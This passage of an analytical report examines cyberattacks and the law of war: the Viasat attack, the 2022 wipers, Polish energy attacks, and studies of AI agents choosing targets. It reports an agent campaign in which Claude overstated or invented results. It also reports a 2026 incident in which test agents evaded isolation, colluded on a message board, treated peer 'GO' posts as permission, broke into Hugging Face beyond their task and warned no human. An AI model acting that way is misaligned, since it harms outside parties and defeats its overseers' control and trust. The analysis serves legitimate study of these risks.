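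The United States, Britain and the EU blamed Russia that May. Blinken's *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (2022) gave the American view that Russia had meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. Britain believed the Ukrainian military was the primary target, according to Wired-Gov's *Russia behind cyber attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022). The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* (2022) lists Ukrainian public institutions as targets alongside the armed forces.

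MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reports that the Ukrainian army relied on Viasat for command and control and suffered an immediate and significant loss of communication. Viasat says the attack hit only a consumer part of the network and spared the government users it managed directly. These accounts can both be true, because Viasat sold most of its service through distributors and rarely dealt with the end customers. Ukrainian units could have bought ordinary subscriptions, in which case their modems were on the same part of the network as those of households and small firms.

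The best-known damage outside Ukraine was to German wind power. Security Affairs' *EU condemns Russian cyber operations against Ukraine* reports that 5,800 Enercon turbines became unreachable. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) mentions disrupted maintenance but not lost electricity.

### A lawful target and the harm around it

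The invasion was illegal, but the law of war judges each attack separately from the decision to go to war. The army's use of KA-SAT probably made at least part of the network a military objective, since on the prevailing view any military use is enough. Cutting an enemy's command links in the first hours of an invasion also gives the attacker a definite military advantage.

States would disagree about whether the operation was an attack. France would count it as one because the modems stopped working until somebody acted to restore them. A state that requires physical damage probably would not, because Viasat found no damaged components and a factory reset could restore the modems. The standard in Ukraine's Green Paper, which depends on whether a system needs new physical components, is harder to apply. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by 30 March 2022, but only because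 this was often the quickest way to reconnect people.

If the Viasat operation was an attack, it also had to be proportionate. The American, British and German governments described lost service abroad, little of which would count as harm to a state that defines damage narrowly. Even a state that counted lost service might not consider a broadband outage excessive compared with the military advantage of crippling an army's communications.

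The harm inside Ukraine is harder to judge. Fortune (2022) reports that the police and other institutions lost satellite service too. Ambulance dispatchers and families deciding whether to flee would have needed a connection more than usual that morning. But any resulting deaths would be difficult to separate from the other effects of the invasion. On the known facts, the operation probably did not violate the proportionality rule, partly because the rule covers so little of the harm.

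The duty to choose the least harmful feasible means is a more serious problem for the attackers. Suppose the attack disabled 3,000 modems in Ukraine, 300 of them belonging to the army, and 27,000 abroad. Sparing the modems abroad would have cut the number of disabled civilian modems from 29,700 to 2,700 while still disabling all 300 army modems.

It is unclear whether the attackers could have confined the attack more narrowly. Viasat could tell that some of the modems sending hostile traffic were in Ukraine, so the network held some location data. Attackers who could command the modems may have been able to see it too. If so, it is hard to justify hitting modems in the rest of Europe. Picking out only the army's modems would have been much harder, because even Viasat often did not know who its end customers were.

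Under Biller's approach to NotPetya, only peacetime rules would protect the German wind farms, so harm to them might not count in the proportionality calculation. The law of war would then give an attacker less reason to worry about civilians in a country outside the war than about the enemy's civilians.

### What the attackers foresaw

No public evidence establishes whether the attackers expected to disable modems outside Ukraine. Blinken called the effects abroad "spillover", which suggests a side effect. The EU referred to "indiscriminate communication outages" in its declaration, which appears in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022). Neither phrase shows what the attackers knew. According to Aerospace America, much of what the public knows comes from Viasat's overview, a Johns Hopkins University study of open sources and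 one researcher's examination of a single modem. These sources would not reveal the attackers' plans.

The attackers probably knew that their commands would reach other countries, because KA-SAT broadband was openly sold across Europe and they had been inside the satellite's management network. It is much less certain that they knew about the turbines, because a modem at a wind farm may look like any other modem to someone managing the network. Even if they could not foresee the effect on the turbines, they still had to consider the households and businesses they did know about.

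Researchers at SentinelLabs linked the attack to a modem wiper they called AcidRain. AcidRain may have acted on its own once it was on a modem, but Viasat describes an attacker who moved through the network and issued the commands. Human control therefore did not keep the effects inside Ukraine. Once modems began going offline in large numbers, anyone who wanted to call off the attack had at most 45 minutes.

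### The wipers of early 2022

HermeticWiper had struck the day before. ESET (2022) found it on hundreds of computers in at least five Ukrainian organisations, and Microsoft later counted 19 targeted organisations. CaddyWiper appeared at a Ukrainian bank on 14 March, and other wipers hit broadcasters and government networks. Microsoft's *An overview of Russia's cyberattack activity in Ukraine* (2022) counted 37 destructive incidents in the six and a half weeks from 23 February. It linked HermeticWiper and CaddyWiper, with moderate confidence, to Unit 74455 of the GRU, the unit behind NotPetya. Russia has denied involvement in the HermeticWiper attack, according to CCDCOE's *HermeticWiper malware attack* (2022).

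Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), published four months into the war, says Russia had been "careful" to confine its wipers to specific networks inside Ukraine. Microsoft had a broad view of the attacks because it was helping to defend Ukrainian networks and received data from computers around the world. But its description fits only the wipers aimed at organisations' computers. Recorded Future's *Overview of the 9 Distinct Data Wipers Used in the Ukraine War* (2022) also counts AcidRain, the wiper used in the Viasat attack, whose effects spread beyond Ukraine.

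HermeticWiper also reached machines outside Ukraine. Symantec found it in Latvia and Lithuania, at two contractors that worked for the Ukrainian government. Zero Day's *Second Wiper Attack Strikes Systems in Ukraine and Two Neighboring Countries* (2022) gives good reason to doubt that this was spillover, as accounts of the war often describe it. Both contractors also had offices in Ukraine, and Symantec had found no infections there. Its technical director, Vikram Thakur, called the attack "extremely targeted" and thought the attackers did not care where the organisations were. SecurityWeek adds that the attackers had broken into a Lithuanian victim's network in November, three months before the wiper ran.

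So Microsoft was probably right that the attackers had confined HermeticWiper to chosen networks, but wrong that all of those networks were in Ukraine. By 1 March, ESET had seen no sign that other countries were targets, perhaps because its products were not on the contractors' machines. Later that year, attackers deployed ransomware called Prestige against logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland, according to ESET (2023). In these cases, Ukraine's border did not mark the limit of the damage the attackers intended.

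### Confined attacks on civilians

An attack can stay confined to its intended target and still violate distinction. If an army deliberately shells a school and every shell hits it, the accuracy makes the violation clearer. A wiper that destroys only a civilian bank's files is similar, assuming that destroying files counts as an attack.

Many of the wipers' victims look civilian. By Microsoft's count, 32 per cent of the destructive incidents affected national, regional or city government, and more than 40 per cent were aimed at critical infrastructure organisations. HermeticWiper's victims included financial and agricultural organisations. According to ESET, in January 2023 attackers used five wipers against a Ukrainian news agency and another against local government. Schmitt and Biller's argument about the banks and media organisations that NotPetya hit applies here too.

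These percentages don't show how many of the attacks were unlawful. A city government may do only civilian work, or it may also help the army house troops. Microsoft reports that some later attacks targeted railways and transport systems carrying weapons and military supplies, and those systems could have been lawful targets. The two Baltic contractors are hard to classify because Thakur would not say what work they did for the Ukrainian government.

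Attackers who have selected an organisation also need to decide which of its machines to destroy. According to Microsoft, HermeticWiper quickly reached every computer joined to a targeted organisation's network. Suppose a railway company has 400 such computers, and 20 of them schedule military trains. The attackers may have a strong case for disabling the 20. But the wiper doesn't check what a computer does, so it would also destroy the files on the other 380, which handle passenger tickets, wages and track safety. The attackers would need to show that they could not feasibly separate the two groups, or at least count the harm to the 380 in the proportionality calculation.

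### Limits in the code and choices by operators

A worm called HermeticWizard spread HermeticWiper between computers in at least one organisation, but it contacted only local addresses. Recorded Future says this limit in its code helped contain the attack by preventing the kind of external spread seen with NotPetya.

That explanation is incomplete, because NotPetya had a similar partial limit and still crossed borders through companies' private networks. HermeticWizard was also a weak worm. One of its two ways of spreading was to try a very short list of passwords, which ESET thought unlikely to work even on poorly protected networks.

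The operators' choices probably mattered more:

| Malware | Limits in the code | What the operators chose |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Used one Windows flaw only on local networks | Software used by thousands of organisations |
| HermeticWiper | Its worm contacted only local addresses | Individual organisations, often entered well in advance |
| CaddyWiper | Could not spread by itself; spared one kind of server | Individual organisations |

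Microsoft contrasts NotPetya with HermeticWiper, which the attackers fitted to each victim's network through "labor-intensive preparation". In several cases they took over the system an organisation used to manage its computers and distributed the wiper through it. That system covers the organisation's own machines, so the wiper's reach largely matched the network they had chosen. Because the attackers had selected the victims themselves, they had little need for code that checked whether a machine was a target.

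The one check in CaddyWiper made it quit if it was running on the primary domain controller, the server that manages the other computers on a network. ESET guesses that the attackers wanted to keep their access to the network, and Recorded Future repeats this explanation. The check did nothing to separate military machines from civilian ones. Cisco Talos saw no sign that CaddyWiper could spread by itself, and an inability to spread limits an attack more effectively than any counter or expiry date.

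Defenders also helped limit the damage. Microsoft says its software repeatedly stopped malware that could otherwise have spread widely inside organisations. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but it gives a specific example, a wiper blocked at a shipping company in Lviv. This helps explain why the wipers did less damage than they might have inside the chosen networks, but not why they rarely appeared elsewhere. A worm as aggressive as NotPetya would probably have spread to some poorly defended networks.

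Choosing victims by hand takes time, which limits how many an attacker can hit. Of the 37 incidents Microsoft counted, 22 came in the first week. Attacks may have slowed because the attackers had used up the networks they prepared before the invasion, though better defences and changing military priorities could also explain it. An attacker who wants to hit more organisations without hiring more people has a reason to automate the selection, but that would remove the main restraint on these wipers, which was that people chose the victims.

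The attackers' motives are unknown. They may have wanted to avoid drawing NATO countries into the war, or to keep their tools secret for longer. Concern for civilians is a poor explanation, given the targets they chose.

### Poland, December 2025

Destructive attacks on civilian services continued after 2022. The Kyivstar operation cut off millions of Ukrainians in December 2023. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 against more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. It calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

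The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software stopped the wiper after it had started on more than 100 machines, and customers did not lose heat. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) discloses an attack on a second, smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. That attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on.

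It is unclear who was responsible. CERT Polska traced the infrastructure behind the attacks to a group that The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to the FSB, Russia's security service. ESET and the security company Dragos had attributed the attacks, with moderate confidence, to a different group. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm, another name for the GRU's Unit 74455, took part.

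Poland was not at war with Russia, so the law of war probably did not apply. In wartime, trying to cut off heating during snowstorms could count as an attack even on the narrowest published view, as in Schmitt's example of a power grid in winter. CERT Polska reports no accidental spread to other organisations. As with the Ukrainian wipers, this lack of spread does little to excuse the attackers, because a plant that heats homes is a civilian object unless it also serves the military in some significant way.

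The attack on the farms was at least partly automated. Devices failed in ascending order of their network addresses, which suggests that the attackers did not rank them by function once inside a site. People had chosen the sites, and a simple procedure then attacked the devices it could reach.

The manufacturer seems to have been a target of opportunity with no connection to the energy companies. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska describes a separate wiper used there, which it calls LazyWiper and thinks a language model largely wrote. One function contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, and it overwrote files in a way that was apparently meant to save time but took longer. Like CaddyWiper, LazyWiper stopped if it was running on a domain controller. The attackers broke into the company and released the wiper themselves, and nothing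 in CERT Polska's account suggests that a language model chose the victim.

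## How language models choose targets: an espionage campaign and laboratory tests

A language model probably wrote much of LazyWiper, but people decided where to release it. An AI agent could make part of that decision, because a language model can read what it finds on a network and infer who uses each machine.

A fixed target test, such as one that looks for an Iranian time zone, treats a hospital's server and a barracks' server alike. A language model could read the folder names, staff lists and appointment records on the hospital's server and work out what the server is for. It might also find an email showing that a second organisation depends on the same server. In principle, an agent could learn some of the facts that determine military status and that can't be learned from a serial number.

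A language model is less predictable than a fixed test, though. It may give different answers on the same evidence or draw a wrong conclusion from good evidence. Outdated records can also mislead it, and someone who expects an attack may plant false ones to make a command post look like a clinic.

Security testers already have to deal with planted evidence. *ATOBench* (2026) tests security-testing agents on targets that show them false evidence. Its instructions require the agents to treat every page, message and document from the target as untrusted, and forbid them to stop merely because something on the target describes it as secure. These rules make sense for a security test, but an agent that followed them in a war might disregard a true notice that a server belongs to a hospital.

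### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude, the company's language model, to break into computer networks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

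Human operators chose which organisations to target. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including looking for weaknesses, breaking in, trying stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data. The operators decided when to move from examining a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes; in another, two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. In both, Claude worked at least six times as long as the operator.

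Claude made much of the choice of which machines to go after within each organisation. It mapped the networks, identified the valuable systems and worked out which passwords gave access to which systems, while the operators reviewed the passwords and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. In a destructive operation, much of the task of distinguishing military from civilian targets would come at this stage. If only a few of a railway company's computers scheduled military trains, for example, the attacker would have to tell them apart from the rest.

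The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the company's estimate, based on the pace and volume of requests. The company published no calculation and could see only what the group did with Claude. The campaign was espionage outside any armed conflict, so it was not an attack in the legal sense. It is good evidence of how much work people will hand to an agent, but not of how an agent would treat the distinction between civilian and military systems, because the operators had no need to make it.

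### Why false findings matter

Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company does not say how often these errors occurred.

A false password does a spy little harm because the failed login exposes it, but a mistake about who uses a machine may go unnoticed. Suppose an agent finds a folder called "logistics" and reports that the server handles an army's supply orders, when it belongs to a food distributor. A wiper would run equally well on either organization's server, so the person who approved the attack may never learn that it hit the wrong one.

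Overstatement is a problem even when the agent has correctly identified who owns a target. A report that exaggerates the importance of a minor army server could lead a commander to accept disproportionate civilian harm. A confident report can also hide doubt about whether an object is military, and the presumption that the object is civilian protects it only if somebody notices that doubt.

Human approval helps less if the person sees only the agent's summary. To catch a mistake about who owns a system, the person would have to examine the underlying evidence, which takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points to an earlier problem, which is that a language model may have to interpret the rules for when an agent must consult a person, even if those rules are written in code. For example, an agent that must ask before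 touching any medical system won't ask if it has mistaken a clinic for an army depot. Requiring approval for every destructive action would leave less to interpret, but it would slow the operation.

### Refusing orders and choosing targets

The simplest experiments test whether a model refuses an openly unlawful request. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 prompts that each asked for help breaking a rule of the law of war, for example by disguising fighters as civilians. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 100 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked for a program that would attack hospitals, some models objected but still returned part of the code.

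These refusal rates are high, but the requests were easy to recognise as unlawful. Mavi and colleagues describe the prompts as simple and explicit, and each conversation contained only one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, with no guarantee that they will persist over longer exchanges or when a model works with little supervision. Someone planning an unlawful attack would also have little reason to tell the model that the target is a hospital when they could give only its network address.

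Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what models choose when nobody asks them to break the law. Each simulation put six fictional countries, all played by the same model, into an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp. Three models were tested, with 30 simulations each.

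| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |

Both experiments tested GPT-4o. It refused almost 99 per cent of the openly unlawful prompts in one, but struck at least one civilian target in about a third of its simulations in the other. Refusing plainly criminal requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will choose lawful targets when its task is to win a war.

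The percentages in the table make the models' behaviour seem worse than it was, because a single civilian strike was enough for a whole simulation to count as a breach. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, with six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns. Counts of individual strikes are more informative. About one in six of LLaMA 3.1's strikes on civilian or dual-use targets hit a civilian one, compared with about one in 17 for Gemini 2.5.

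The dual-use strikes may have been lawful, depending on the harm and advantage expected from each. But the choices became more dangerous as the simulations went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure from past conflicts, and the average for the targets struck rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether officers given the same list would have done better. The list included cyber operations, but the analysis left them out, so the results concern missiles and bombs.

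### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this simulation on newer models. The closest study, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. In each scenario, the model played a commander and wrote a plan. Other language models graded the plan against checklists that three experts in military law wrote.

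Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with plans that complied with the law in 92 per cent of the places where they could have broken it. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 per cent. Three large models whose weights anyone can download scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent, and three small models between 31 and 38.5 per cent. The most common violation was disproportionate force, followed by attacks on protected sites.

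The differences among the best models may mean little. Li and colleagues checked this grading method on 27 scenarios and found that the grading models agreed with human experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time. The three models that graded the plans were also among the nine tested.

The small models' results are relevant to attack software because a tool inside a military network with no internet connection could not reach the largest models, which run in data centres. It would have to carry a model small enough to run on the hardware it found there. Compressing a small model to save memory reduced compliance further, in one case from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Small models are improving quickly, so these figures may soon be out of date, but an agent that has to work alone is likely to have a weaker model than one that people can supervise over a connection.

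Li and colleagues think most violations happened because models overlooked a legal constraint, since the models that mentioned more of the constraints also obeyed more of them. This is plausible, although a more capable model would probably mention and obey more constraints anyway. Asking models to reason step by step raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, which gives the explanation some support.

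The three small models had both the lowest refusal rates and the lowest compliance, so their claim that refusals are "completely decoupled" from compliance is too strong. The claim does fit GPT-5.4 Pro, which refused more scenarios than Claude Opus 4.6 and complied less often in the rest.

Conflicting evidence reduced the quality of the models' plans more than missing evidence did. Claude Opus 4.6's plans scored 0.84 out of 1 for tactical quality with full information. The score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced the same share with conflicting reports. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. The score measures military competence, so the drop doesn't show that the models harmed more civilians. But an agent that handles contradictions this way would be bad at judging whether a server is civilian when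 its old records mention an army unit and its new ones mention a clinic.

### Staying within an authorised scope

Security testers attack a client's systems with permission, and their authorised scope lists the systems they may target. Staying within that scope resembles respecting the civilian–military distinction in one way, because testers must leave some reachable machines alone even if attacking them would help.

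*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 tasks that an agent could complete only by going outside its permitted scope. In one, the agent had to check whether an ordinary account could read a restricted help-desk ticket, but it was not allowed to change who owned any ticket. Reassigning the ticket was the only way to read it, so an agent that followed the rules had to give up.

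The researchers counted 558 violations in 1,440 runs, or 39 per cent. They were certain of 227 because the agent had submitted an answer it could only have found out of scope. A language model identified the other 331 from records of the agents' actions. An expert checked a sample of 50 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 36, so the true share is probably closer to a third.

The models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed in scope in 34 per cent of its runs, and a model called Trinity in 87 per cent. But Trinity completed only 12 per cent of the tasks when it had no restrictions, so it may often have stayed in scope only because it failed before it reached the boundary. Claude Opus 4.8 is better evidence that a model can be both capable and restrained. It completed more of the unrestricted tasks than Sonnet and stayed in scope about twice as often.

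In 46 runs the agent crossed the boundary and found the answer but did not submit it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had gone out of scope and then look for a permitted route. This is better than carrying on, but it would not have helped the owner if the forbidden step had been wiping a disk.

These rates overstate what would happen in most real work, where there is usually a permitted way to reach the goal. The agents may have realised they were in a test, which could have made them either more careful or less careful. But the Hugging Face intrusion showed that agents outside such tests also exceed their scope.

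In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formed 20 pairs of security testers with similar experience and gave everyone eight hours on identical practice networks. Only one member of each pair could use an AI agent, which ran on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Of the 20 testers with the agent, 15 went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Testers with the agent took 505 out-of-scope actions in total, and those without it took eight.

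Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the 505 out-of-scope actions, but even without them, people with the agent went out of scope more than those without it. Doing more work doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, since people with the agent made fewer than three times as many valid findings as the others but took more than 60 times as many out-of-scope actions. They supervised the agent actively, and about a fifth of their interventions restricted or stopped what it was doing. Supervision may have helped somewhat, because the agent working alone went out of scope 73 times in its single run, more than in 16 of the 20 supervised runs. The study used only one model, and others might behave better.

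### What the tests leave out

In the military tests, the scenario includes most of what the model needs to know about a target. The options in Drinkall's simulation identify a hospital as a hospital, so a model that bombs one has not mistaken it for a barracks. On a real network, an agent might see only a machine's name, some open connections and a few user accounts, so it could attack a hospital by mistake even if it would never knowingly choose to.

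The security tests use working computers, but their written limits specify only which systems the agent has permission to test. A client might authorise tests on a hospital's systems and forbid them on an army contractor's. An agent could follow those limits perfectly without considering who is a civilian.

Neither kind of experiment tests whether an agent can work out from incomplete evidence that one server belongs to an army and another to a clinic. An agent could score highly on both legal compliance and staying in scope without ever identifying an unlabelled machine. Researchers could test this ability on a practice network with realistic records. They would also need human analysts to examine the same machines for comparison, since people misidentify machines too.

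### How specific the goal is

An agent's need to identify targets depends partly on how much a person has already decided. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) propose a five-level scale for this, based on what the person decides when launching the system.

| Level | The person states | The system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target, the method and the steps | Nothing of substance |
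| 2 | The target and the type of method | The exact technique |
| 3 | The target | The method |
| 4 | A group or area containing possible targets | Targets within it, and the method |
| 5 | An objective | Which targets to attack, and how |

At the first three levels, somebody has named the target and can check before launch that it is a military objective, but at level 5 there may be no specific target to check. Suppose an officer tells an agent to disrupt an enemy army's fuel supply. The agent could attack the pumps at a military depot, but it could also attack a commercial refinery, a railway's booking system or a port's power supply. All of these would serve the goal, and some would also cut off fuel for ambulances. The officer still has a duty to verify targets, but has in effect left the choice of target to the agent.

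Saito and colleagues contrast such a system with a worm, which carries out decisions that people made before its release. The contrast is not a sharp one, because a worm's makers may not know which machines it will reach, but they have fixed the rule by which it selects them. A lawyer could quickly read and reject CanisterWorm's country test, but would have almost nothing to review in a one-sentence goal.

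Saito and colleagues are concerned with civilians who launch such agents during a war. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, which usually requires a close causal link between the person's actions and the harm. If the agent makes the decisions that cause the harm hours or days later, the person who launched it may count as much like someone who works in a weapons factory. Saito and colleagues think this result is inconsistent with the rule's purpose, because the person deliberately set the agent on a military target.

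The scale is harder to apply than it looks in the table because a "target" can be an organisation, a site or a single machine. In one of their scenarios, a volunteer sends an agent against a named military logistics provider. They rate this level 5, but it could also be level 4 because the volunteer has limited the agent to one organisation. The Claude campaign seems closest to level 4, because people named organisations and the model found systems inside them. The operators' later approvals do not affect the level, which depends only on the instructions at launch.

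A survey by Yu and colleagues suggests that vaguer instructions make boundaries harder to keep. Of 60 security testers who usually gave a model a whole goal to pursue, 26 named straying beyond the scope or safety limits among their most frequent problems, compared with one of the 18 who used a model only for help with individual steps. The respondents were volunteers and could name at most two problems, so the exact shares mean little, but the difference is large.

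Even a precise instruction may not last. Saito and colleagues describe an agent whose user asked it to suggest emails to delete but take no action itself. The agent lost that restriction when its software condensed the earlier conversation to save space. It began deleting emails and continued despite repeated orders to stop, until the user shut the program down. A tester in the survey also said that limits can disappear when a long session is condensed, and that a model may not follow them consistently even when they remain.

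Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting AI agents should record the level of each launch. They concede that this would miss anyone who runs an agent on their own computer. An armed force could keep such records for its own agents, and an investigator could then see whether a person had named the target. The investigator would still need a separate record of the agent's work to tell whether it was following its instructions when it acted.

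## The Hugging Face intrusion: AI agents attack a company outside their task

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a civilian company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI had assigned each agent a specific piece of software to attack, and nobody had told any of them to attack Hugging Face. Agents had also strayed out of scope in laboratory tests, but only on systems that researchers had set up for the tests.

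### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but the agents got around both restrictions through a shared software service, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it.

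The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, did that investigation with Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving each other messages and reach the internet; an OpenAI team notices some of this |
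| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they let it continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10 July | One agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
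| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own test and says so publicly |

OpenAI learned of its role only after the intrusion. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert two days later, and only because the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own network. An armed force in that position could not have called off the attack on Hugging Face, because it would not have known that its own software was responsible.

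Early press accounts differ on how many agents took part. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a single agent. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands, so most never found the board. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

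Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's later report adds that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and used a few accounts belonging to customers of other services, some as stepping stones. In wartime, most of this would probably count as spying rather than an attack. But the agents had enough access to do much more damage, and the volume of their earlier activity had crashed OpenAI's shared service, much as the Morris worm and Welchia overloaded networks.

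### What the agents knew about their scope

According to METR, each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail the task if it used any other method. METR mentions no rule about other companies in its summary, but the agents seem to have understood that other companies were off limits. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems.

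METR used an AI model to search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were acting outside their task. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. The samples were small, but the reasoning that OpenAI published also supports this finding. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution.

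These findings contradict an earlier suggestion by Fortune (2026) that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Fortune relied partly on Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the intrusion. Carreira said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That may well be true, but an intruder can be careful and still know that it has no permission to be there.

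### Refusals and partial limits

Some agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that saw others gaining access to Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." Neither OpenAI nor METR counts the refusals, but METR's figures give a rough upper limit for one group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. At most about 50 stayed out, and some of those may just have been busy with something else.

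Other agents took part but limited their actions. One noticed that a key it held could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key that way because of the ethical risks, but it went on using stolen credentials. Another agent, which had found a way to send email, asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner to request access. It dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access.

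The vetoing agent has the same name on the board as the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data from the company's servers. If they were the same agent, it objected to manipulating one person but not to breaking into a company. This may be because models learn to avoid kinds of misconduct that are easy to recognise. That would fit the laboratory tests in which models refused almost every openly unlawful request but still chose civilian targets when trying to win a war. Such an agent might refuse to attack a hospital but still disable the data centre the hospital depends on.

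No agent warned a human. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, so the warning went to the agents carrying out the attack. Giving agents an obvious way to contact a person might help, but the ones that said they had no way to report did not look for one.

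A military operator with a duty to call off unlawful attacks could not rely on agents like these to report them. Hundreds of these agents could have known that something had gone wrong, but the people responsible for them learned of it from other sources.

### How the agents influenced each other

The message board probably turned a few agents' misconduct into a large attack. METR estimates that about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were involved before one of them confirmed that it could extract data from Hugging Face's servers. The figure then rose quickly to more than 90 per cent.

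Running more agents makes it more likely that at least one will attack a company outside its task. Suppose each agent, working alone, has a one in a thousand chance of deciding to break into an outside company. Among 1,200 agents, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one will. If the agents can't communicate, the expected number of intruders is 1.2. If they share discoveries and copy whoever succeeds, it may be in the hundreds. A tester who tried 100 agents separately would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no intrusions.

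Agents also treated messages from each other as permission. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent, which had no authority to grant permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent went ahead, writing that "GO authorization arrived".

The agents could restrain each other, for example by posting a "hold" or a "veto". This worked for the email and in some other cases. But METR also found that one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when none had answered. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature can prove which agent sent a message, but not that the sender has the right to give orders. In a war, the enemy might also find a way to post on such a channel.

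Some agents drifted away from their original goal altogether. One observed that the task had been a hacking challenge and that the agents had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Others ran experiments because the results might help the group, even though the experiments would probably make them fail their own tasks. By the time of the attack, many agents were also pursuing a goal that no person had given them, so their behavior can't be explained only by OpenAI's goal overriding its limits.

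### Three explanations

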